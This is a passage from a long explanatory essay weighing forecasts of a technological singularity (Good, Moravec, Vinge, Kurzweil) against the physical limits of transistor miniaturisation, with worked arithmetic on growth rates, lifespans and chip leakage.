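# Is a technological singularity within a human lifetime credible? The forecasts and the argument from the limits of miniaturisation

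## What is a technological singularity, and why would transistor size matter to it?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes technology progress too fast for people to follow or predict. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the term its present use in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularised it.

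Forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity since the 1960s. Many of the dates fell within their readers' lifetimes, and many came from extrapolating the growth of computing power. Critics answer that this growth came from shrinking transistors, the tiny switches on a computer chip, and that physical limits leave little room to shrink them further.

### Three meanings of the word

People use "singularity" for at least three different ideas. Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), called them accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion.

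Kurzweil's version of the singularity is based on accelerating change. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so the pace of change grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period rather than adding a constant amount. He thinks the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and so expects the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (That figure counts each decade at the pace reached by its end. A smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000.) His singularity is the period when the curve looks vertical. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, concedes that nothing becomes infinite, and the change would be a break only for people trying to keep up with unaided brains.

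Vinge's version of the singularity, described in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), is a point where "our models must be discarded" because something smarter than people has taken over the inventing. A forecaster would have to be about as smart as that mind to know what it would do next. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves would play chess at its level, though others could still predict that it would win, so some forecasts about a smarter mind may still be possible. Vinge considers superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He thought such intelligence could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

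The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. His argument runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can.
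4. Those machines would be better designers still. The loop repeats and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument is weakest where it assumes that the process will keep repeating. A runaway requires each improvement to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to only 0.9 of another, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10, and the process dies out. At 1.1, the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. Good's four steps do not establish whether the true figure is above or below one.

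The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which depends on faster hardware. Suppose that hardware doubles in speed after every two years of design work, and that machines with human-level ability do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have become infinite. Chalmers says that physical limits rule this out, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so machines could still become much faster than brains.

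A speed explosion needs faster chips, but Good's loop does not strictly need them, since a "better machine" might be a better program on the same chip. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production, and says the software loop might be enough by itself.

The three ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms contradict one another. For example, someone who extends the historical growth of computing smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the new minds will not change the pace, which contradicts the explosion. They also assume that the world after that arrival is predictable, which contradicts the horizon.

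### Why a forecast of AGI is not enough

Many forecasts that people cite about the singularity are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers separates the two by rewriting Good's argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has a premise for each level: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way. Someone who forecasts AGI is committed to the first premise, or to a somewhat stronger version of it, but can consistently reject the other two.

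AGI is not a singularity in the other senses either. In Kurzweil's account, it is a milestone on the curve, and people might still keep up with the pace of change when it arrives. In Vinge's account, a machine with only human ability should be about as predictable as a human.

The gap between AGI and a singularity may be short, though. Software is easy to copy and can run fast, and Vinge counted a human-equivalent mind at high speed as "weak superhumanity". A million AGI researchers working at ten times human speed would be extraordinary. Good's loop might even start before AGI existed, through a system that was brilliant at AI research and poor at everything else. A survey about AGI is therefore evidence about one step, and its relevance to a singularity depends on the other steps. People tend to miss this in public discussion. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam collects 2026 statements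 by technology executives that the singularity has begun or is near, and finds that they use the word for different things.

### How long is a lifetime?

A forecast "within a human lifetime" is hard to check unless we know whose lifetime is meant. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years, and an average of 50.3 further years for someone aged 30. An adult who is 30 in 2026 can therefore expect to live until about 2076, and a child born in 2026 until about 2105.

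These are averages with a wide spread. By the same tables, about 60% of 30-year-olds reach 80, and about 26% reach 90, which would be in 2086. Of the newborns, 59% live to 80. The dates are probably too early, because Arias and colleagues apply 2024 death rates to a whole life, which assumes no further medical progress. Tsai (2026), in *Provisional Data*, reports that the US death rate fell another 4.6% in 2025, to a record low. The figures are American, so the dates would be earlier for people in countries with shorter lives.

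That leaves 50 years on the strict reading and nearly 80 on the loose one, so a singularity could still happen within a lifetime even if progress is much slower than the enthusiasts expect.

### The computing terms

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. Two switches in a row pass current only when both are on, which is the logical operation "and". Engineers combine a few such operations to build circuits that add, compare and store numbers. One standard circuit for adding a single column of binary digits uses 28 transistors. Size matters because space on a chip is expensive, and halving both the length and the width of a transistor lets four fit in the space of one.

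Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, a count of 10 billion transistors grows to 20 billion after two years and 320 billion after ten. The engineer Gordon Moore was describing what his industry had achieved, and the pattern doesn't follow from any law of physics. Kurzweil quotes an IBM research head who suggested that it was just "a set of industry expectations and goals".

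Because such growth covers huge ranges, people count it in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Going from a thousand to a million is three orders of magnitude. Something that doubles every two years grows by one order of magnitude in about 6.6 years and by three in about 20.

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 1.2. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion) performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

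Price-performance is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. If $1,000 buys 10¹² FLOP/s this year and 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s next year, price-performance has doubled. A manufacturer can double it without changing the chip, by halving the price.

Effective compute also accounts for better software. It is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A method is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach the same level of performance. For example, if a company trains an AI system with ten times the physical computation it used in the reference year, and its newer methods need only a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute has grown 30-fold.

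### The miniaturisation objection

With these terms the case against the forecasts fits into four premises:

1. Forecasts of a singularity rest on exponential growth in computing power.
2. That growth rests on shrinking transistors.
3. The shrinking will soon end.
4. The computing power available by then will be too little for a singularity.

If all four premises are true, the forecasts lose their support, but the objection fails if even one is false. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 41%. A false premise would not show that a singularity is coming, and the forecasts would still have to be judged on their other merits.

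Some of the forecasts rest on computing growth. Vinge says he based his expectation of superhuman intelligence "largely" on the hardware trend. But Good's argument contains no growth rate for hardware, and Chalmers thinks that software is the bigger bottleneck and that hardware trends are a poor guide to dates. His point weakens both dates read off a hardware curve and objections that assume hardware is the deciding factor.

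Kurzweil argued in 2001 that growth in computing does not depend on shrinking transistors. He accepted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, with transistor features only a few atoms wide, but expected computing to keep growing. His evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The speed that $1,000 bought had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Most of that history came before the integrated circuit. Mechanical calculators gave way to electrical relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and then chips. This is a fair reply to the claim that exponential growth began with small transistors, but four past replacements do not establish that a fifth will arrive on time. Computing power can also grow without smaller transistors or a new technology, because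 a bigger chip holds more transistors of the same size and a customer with enough money can buy more chips.

The end of transistor shrinking is the premise that believers in a singularity can most easily grant, as Kurzweil did, but a lot depends on whether growth in computing power then slows or stops. If a singularity needed a thousand times today's computing power, doubling every two years would supply it by about 2046. Doubling every four years would take until about 2066, when someone aged 30 in 2026 would be 70.

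People who make the objection usually leave the fourth premise unstated, and it may be the hardest to defend. It depends on how much computing power the world will have when growth stops and how much a singularity requires, and the second figure has always been a guess. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines where the participants compared computers with the human brain. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were within three orders of magnitude of a brain's computing power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could have left the machines as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

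Three orders of magnitude and ten differ by a factor of ten million. If computing power doubles every two years, an increase of three orders takes about 20 years and an increase of ten takes about 66. Vinge accepted that if the figure of ten was right, hardware might level off first and the singularity might never come, although the obstacle he had in mind was the difficulty of designing ever more complex chips. So the end of shrinking can rule out a singularity only when combined with an estimate of how much computing power is enough.

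## How did earlier forecasters reach their dates, and how have they fared?

The miniaturisation objection begins with the claim that forecasts of a singularity rest on exponential growth in computing power. Of the four best-known early forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil based their dates largely on the falling cost of computing, though Kurzweil denied that this fall depended on shrinking transistors. The fourth, Good, did not use a hardware trend to reach his date.

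### Good, Moravec and Vinge

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He held that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons store meanings and memories. The century ended without such a machine. Good may have been unlucky rather than wrong, since he said only that it was more likely than not, but nobody built a working AI from his theory of memory either.

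Moravec estimated how much computing a brain does and when people could afford that much. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his answers changed. In 1974 he counted the brain's switching operations and arrived at about 10¹² operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. The price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. He thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could wire a million single-chip computers together in about ten years, but nobody paid for one. By the end of the decade he expected a powerful enough machine in about 20 years, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did.

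In the 1980s Moravec switched to a method that started from the retina. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives a later version of the calculation. The retina detects edges or movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. His earlier version, for *Mind Children* (1988), scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume and gave 10¹³.

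Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in 24 years, but if the cost of computing falls by a factor of 100 every decade, an error of that size moves the date by only ten years. Much of the delay came from a change in the budget he assumed, from that of a giant public project to the price of an ordinary computer. In 1988 he expected a powerful enough supercomputer by 2010 and a powerful enough $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he expected a powerful enough $1,000 machine by about 2030 and human-level AI by 2040. In *Rise of the Robots*, he gave a slightly later date, expecting robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

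The hardware forecasts did well. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a $1,999 graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The card came five years before the date Moravec forecast, at twice the price he forecast, although a graphics card is only part of a computer.

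By Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, supercomputers matched the brain more than twenty years ago, yet nobody thinks they were close to human ability. In partial defence of his forecast, Moravec (1998) argues in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI improves at the pace at which AI researchers get access to faster machines. Robotics researchers could not use those supercomputers, so on this view the date that matters is when that much computing power becomes cheap.

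Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making "within thirty years" claims for thirty years. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with comments from 2003, when he still found the range reasonable. By then he thought the difficulty of software was the strongest argument against a singularity. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the most a software system can achieve rises with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount, so exponential growth in computing would bring only linear progress in what computers can do.

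Kurzweil has given the most precise dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected both the hardware and the software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, and set the singularity at 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

| Forecaster | Date made | Forecast | Method | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Theory of the brain | Missed |
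| Moravec | 1988 | Brain-equivalent supercomputer by 2010, $10,000 machine by 2020–2030 | Estimate from the retina, falling cost of computing | Hardware arrived by his estimate, without human-level AI by 2010 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Largely the hardware trend | Open until the end of 2030 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Brain-equivalent $1,000 machine by about 2030, human-level AI by 2040 | As in 1988, with a larger figure for the brain | Hardware roughly on time, AI date still open |
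| Kurzweil | 2005, kept in 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity in 2045 | Price-performance of computing, brain scanning | Both dates open, price-performance behind his curve |

### How Kurzweil got 2045

Kurzweil's date comes out of a short calculation. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructed it from the book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). With the numbers filled in, it goes like this:

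1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Ten billion people would therefore perform about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
3. By then the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of $1,000. A billion times 10¹⁷ is 10²⁶, so one year's new machines will match the whole of humanity.
4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A billion such purchases come to 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of humanity. Kurzweil calls this the singularity.

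The figure for the brain is rough. In his 2001 essay Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ and mentioned that some estimates were a hundred times lower. Others are far higher. As with Moravec, the exact figure matters little if growth is fast enough. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years.

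The choice of a billion matters more, and nothing in the calculation supports it. Kurzweil says the early 2030s will not count as the singularity because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machine intelligence equal to all of humanity's would not transform the world if a billion times as much would. The number works better as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the machines made in a year rather than all those running, though the two are probably close if computers last only a few years.

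Kurzweil has also changed what he forecasts for 2045 while keeping the date. In 2005, he described machine intelligence "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today", but in 2024 he described people extending their own minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2045 will have to decide which version to check.

The calculation also leaves out software. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, and he planned to develop the software by copying the brain's methods. Brain scanners were roughly doubling in resolution every year, so he thought it conservative to expect effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that data about the brain may grow exponentially while understanding grows only steadily. Linden was right about the timetable, since neuroscientists still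 have no such models. But AI advanced anyway, mostly because companies trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil now credits new algorithms and "big data" for the breakthroughs. His 2029 date may therefore turn out right by a route he did not describe, which would be little evidence for his method.

### The law of accelerating returns

The calculation needs a reason for price-performance to keep growing, and Kurzweil's reason is the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil gives it a small mathematical model. Let V be price-performance, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that V is proportional to W. It also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers with better computers learn faster. Together these give

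dW/dt = kW,

and the solution is exponential growth, W = W₀eᵏᵗ. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well. That makes k itself grow, and the result is a "double exponential", a curve whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. (His printed solution for this step has t² in the exponent, which is a slower curve, but his assumptions do give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

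The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge, W. If V instead grew with the square root of W, doubling computing power would take four times the knowledge. With spending held constant, the same equations would then make computing power rise in a straight line. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. He may be right, but only measurement can show how V depends on W.

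He fitted the following curve to the machines of the twentieth century, where P is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys:

log₁₀ P = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This gives P of about 10⁹·⁴ for 2000, 10¹⁶ for 2023 and 10²⁶ for 2049. The implied doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045.

The model contains no transistors, and Kurzweil used this feature to answer the miniaturisation objection before most people had made it. In his account, each computing technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. Engineers then move to another technology, and the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. His example in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) was the vacuum tube. Manufacturers kept shrinking tubes until they could shrink them no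 further, and then the transistor, a different kind of device, arrived. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology and expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders with walls made of carbon atoms. He also listed computing with light, DNA and quantum effects.

The sixth technology has not taken over. The newest machines on an updated version of his chart all use Nvidia graphics processors, which are silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology. These processors got faster mainly by doing thousands of calculations in parallel. The growth of the past two decades is therefore evidence that the fifth technology kept improving for longer than he expected, but it does not test his claim about succession.

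### How computing has compared with the curve

Kurzweil's nearer hardware dates are a fair test of his forecasting. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected that much computing power to cost about $1,000 by 2020. The Nvidia card of 2025 performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000 on 32-bit numbers, about 1/200 of what he forecast. Nvidia's most favourable figure, which counts operations on 4-bit numbers and lets the chip skip zeros, is still too low by a factor of about six.

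Kurzweil's own long-run series also shows growth below his curve. In 2005, he wrote that price-performance was doubling about every year. In 2024, he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and put the doubling time at about sixteen months. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied price-performance by about 262,000, roughly 23 times the increase he reported. He nevertheless concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

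A gain of 11,200 times is still huge. Vinge had said that hardware curves levelling off in the early 2000s might be one sign that the singularity was not going to happen, and they did not level off. But Kurzweil's model of double exponential growth requires the doubling time to shrink. On his own figures it has grown from about twelve months to sixteen, so the simple exponential has held up much better than his model.

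Other researchers have measured slower growth. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. Kurzweil's series follows the best machine of each period, and it probably also gained a one-off boost when it moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to specialised AI chips. Neither measurement is wrong, but a forecaster who extends Kurzweil's series assumes that such boosts will continue.

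The slower rates make a great difference to 2045. Going from 10¹⁷ calculations a second for $1,000 to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings. If the 10¹⁷ arrives in 2032, the rest of the timetable depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Year when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | What Kurzweil's date requires | 2045 |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's rate in 2005 | 2062 |
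| 16 months | Kurzweil's rate in 2024 | 2072 |
| 30 months | Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 2107 |

This may be a little unfair to Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts, he gave a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ for the world's yearly production of computing in the early 2030s. The top of that range would mean about 10²⁰ for $1,000. From there, reaching his threshold by 2045 would require a doubling every eight months, while doubling every sixteen months would reach it in about 2059. Either way, his date needs computing to improve at least twice as fast as it has since 2005. Someone aged 30 in 2026 might live to see his threshold if the sixteen-month rate continued, but probably not at the slower rate.

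### S-curves and the "knee"

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil has mistaken an S-curve for an exponential. He says that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. World population and American oil production both looked exponential for a time and then levelled off.

The mistake is easy to make because the two curves start out almost identical. For example, one quantity might double at every step, while another starts out the same way but can never exceed 1,000. The second follows the standard S-curve, or logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to how much of the limit has already been reached.

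| Step | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

After five doublings the curves differ by only 3%, a gap that noise in real data would easily hide. The height of the ceiling is just as hard to see, since an S-curve with a ceiling of a million would also stand at 32 after five steps. Forecasters therefore need to know what causes the limit, because they cannot tell from past growth alone whether it is near, far away or absent.

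Kurzweil grants most of this in his reply. He agrees that Moore's law is an S-curve and that the whole series of computing technologies must eventually meet a limit set by matter and energy, but says that his models do not approach that limit in this century. So he and Modis agree that there is a limit but disagree about how high it is, and fitting a curve to past data can't settle that.

Modis made a more specific prediction about the "knee", the point where an exponential curve appears to turn sharply upwards. Kurzweil treats the knee as the start of explosive growth. Modis says that if the curve is really an S-curve, a quantity will grow only about another 100-fold after its knee. If computing reached its knee in 2005, Modis was wrong, because it has grown by a factor of 11,200 since then. If the knee came in the early 2020s, where Kurzweil now puts "the sharply steepening part" of the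 curve, it is too soon to tell whether Modis was right.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the idea of a knee because an exponential curve does not have one. Something that doubles every year grows by the same proportion each year. If you plot it from 2000 to 2020 on an ordinary scale, it looks flat until about 2016 and then shoots up. If you extend the plot to 2040, the bend moves to about 2036 and the curve looks flat at 2016, so the bend comes from the scale of the plot. Kurzweil can answer, correctly, that people notice a technology only once it becomes large enough to affect them. But then the knee only describes when people notice, and it doesn't support any particular year.

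### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil also applies his law outside computing. In the 2005 book he charts milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first living cells to the personal computer. He plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, with both axes in powers of ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the milestones seem to come faster and faster.

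The biologist P. Z. Myers replied that many of the early events were arbitrary choices. Evolution has no official list of milestones, and a person who chooses freely can produce almost any spacing. Kurzweil answered with a second chart that combined 15 lists from other sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and showed much the same line. That clears him of picking the events to suit himself, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all 15 lists, because modern people drew them up and would all tend to divide recent history more finely than the remote past.

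The technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that every event on the chart, including the "next" one, has already happened. The wait after an event ten years ago therefore cannot have been longer than ten years, while the wait after an event a billion years ago could have been hundreds of millions of years, so the points are bound to drop towards the present. Someone who drew the same kind of chart in 1900 would have found events speeding up towards 1900. I think this is the most damaging of the three objections, because a better list of events would not fix it.

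In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubts that technology in general has been speeding up. He compares his own life with his grandmother's, which ran from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer arrive, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the growth of information technology. His list is as personal as Kurzweil's, and Kurzweil would say that people adjust to change and stop noticing it. But Nordmann's other complaint, that singularity enthusiasts apply Moore's law to fields where it does not belong, has held up well. In 2005, Kurzweil expected biotechnology to overcome most major diseases in the 2010s. In 1999, he had predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019, but the American figure in 2024 was 79.

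This weakens Kurzweil's claim to have found a general law, but it doesn't directly affect his date of 2045, which he calculated from the price of computing. Without the general law, the expectation that a sixth computing technology will arrive on time is based only on four earlier replacements.

### Do forecasters choose dates inside their own lifetimes?

Critics also accuse believers of picking dates early enough to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions that people would one day copy their minds into computers. She found that each predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, the most favourable predictions fall just before the latest date the forecaster could still be alive.

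Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). In a database of 257 predictions about AI, they found 95 that gave a usable date for human-level AI, and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the law held, the dates should have bunched around the end of each forecaster's life, but they were spread widely, with many far earlier and many far later. Maes's observation may well have been right about her small group of colleagues who were predicting immortality for themselves, but it does not describe AI forecasters in general.

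The four forecasters here don't fit the seventy-year version either. Good was 84 at the end of 2000. Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in 2030. Moravec will turn 92 in 2040, and Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045. Kurzweil's date is more suspicious than his age suggests, because he expects medicine to keep him alive until then, but one case is weak evidence.

Armstrong and Sotala did find that forecasters most often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing, and that experts did this as much as anyone else. A forecast that stays 20 years away for half a century has no value as a date. Moravec postponed his early dates in roughly this way, although he gave reasons for each change. Kurzweil has kept to his dates. He put human-level AI 24 years away in 2005 and five years away in 2024, so his forecast, at least, can be proved wrong.

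### Which forecasts needed Moore's law?

Good's forecast did not depend on Moore's law, and in the early 1970s some AI researchers thought existing computers were already sufficient. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The forecasts by Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Kurzweil said this could continue after transistors stopped shrinking, but so far the gains have come from the silicon chips that the miniaturisation objection is about.

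The first premise is therefore true of three of the four forecasters, but most of the hardware they called for already exists. Moravec called for 10¹⁴ operations a second at a consumer price, which is now available for about twice what he had in mind. Kurzweil called for 10¹⁶ for a human-level machine, and supercomputers passed that in 2011. If their figures for the brain are anywhere near right, Moravec's 2040, Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2029 now depend mainly on software, and would not be affected if transistors stopped shrinking tomorrow. Only Kurzweil's 2045 needs many more years of hardware growth, because he defined it as a further billionfold increase in the computing power $1,000 can buy.

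## What stops transistors from shrinking?

The third premise of the miniaturisation objection, that transistors will soon stop shrinking, is the best supported of the four. The distance between neighbouring transistors on the densest chips has fallen by only about a fifth since 2018. Chipmakers still fit more transistors on each square millimetre every few years, but they now do it mostly by changing the transistor's shape, and the gains have become small and expensive.

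### How close are transistors to the size of atoms?

In a transistor, current flows from one contact (the source) to another (the drain) through a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate is a piece of metal beside the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator. It works by drawing electrons into the channel.

Silicon atoms form a crystal whose pattern repeats every 0.54 nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. In the "2 nm" test chip that IBM showed in 2021, the gates were 12 nm long, about 22 repeats of the crystal. The sheets of silicon that carried the current were 5 nm thick, about nine repeats. Neighbouring gates were 44 nm apart, about 81 repeats.

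In *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov estimates that even radical designs could fit at most about one device per nanometre. Reducing the spacing between devices from 44 nm to 1 nm in both directions would fit about 1,900 times as many into the same area. At the pace of Moore's law, chips would reach that density in about 22 years, so the size of atoms alone would end the shrinking within a lifetime. In practice, engineers ran into problems much earlier.

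### Why small transistors leak

Quantum mechanics allows electrons to cross a barrier that they lack the energy to climb, an effect called tunnelling. The chance of this falls exponentially as the barrier gets thicker, so tunnelling hardly matters until the barrier is only a few atoms thick. Chipmakers long used silicon dioxide as the insulator under the gate, and each 0.2 nm reduction in its thickness increased the current leaking through it about tenfold. By the early 2000s the layer was about 1.2 nm thick.

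In 2007 Intel replaced the silicon dioxide insulator between the gate and the channel with a hafnium-based material. A thicker layer of this material gives the gate the same control over the channel, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it. Electrons can also tunnel from source to drain. Researchers expect this to become severe in silicon when gates are shorter than about 5 nm. A better gate insulator would not help, because the channel itself is the barrier between source and drain.

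Heat causes a second kind of leak. Warm electrons have a spread of energies, and even when the transistor is off, a few have enough to get over the barrier in the channel. The share with enough energy falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. A gate voltage V can lower the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron, so below the switching point the current I grows no faster than

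I ∝ e^(qV/kT),

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. For the current to grow tenfold, qV/kT has to rise by ln 10, or about 2.3. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts (mV), so a tenfold change takes at least 2.3 × 26 ≈ 60 mV. Real transistors do slightly worse. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) lists experimental IBM transistors that need about 70 mV.

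Suppose a transistor switches on at 300 mV. With the gate at zero volts, it still leaks 1/100,000 of the current it carries at the switching point. If a designer lowers the switching point to 180 mV to save power, the leakage grows a hundredfold. If each of a chip's 50 billion transistors leaked a billionth of an ampere at 0.7 volts, the chip would waste 35 watts while idle. A hundredfold increase in leakage would raise that to 3,500 watts, about as much as a large electric oven uses.

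Shrinking a transistor does not lower the 60 mV floor, which depends only on temperature. Researchers have built transistors that switch by tunnelling and get below this floor, but they carry too little current to replace ordinary ones.

### Why clock speeds froze

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out how to get both benefits. Under their rule, now called Dennard scaling, a transistor's power use falls in proportion to its area, so the power per unit area stays constant.

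The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed (the number of steps the chip takes each second). The table shows the effect of shrinking every length to 0.7 of its old value, which halves the area.

| Relative to the old chip | Voltage falls too (Dennard scaling) | Voltage stays fixed, clock still speeds up | Voltage and clock both stay fixed |
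|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

The scheme depends on the supply voltage falling. That voltage has to stay well above the switching point or the transistor barely turns on, and the 60 mV floor stopped designers from lowering the switching point much further. Once the supply voltage stopped falling, each new generation would have doubled the heat per square millimetre if clock speeds had kept rising.

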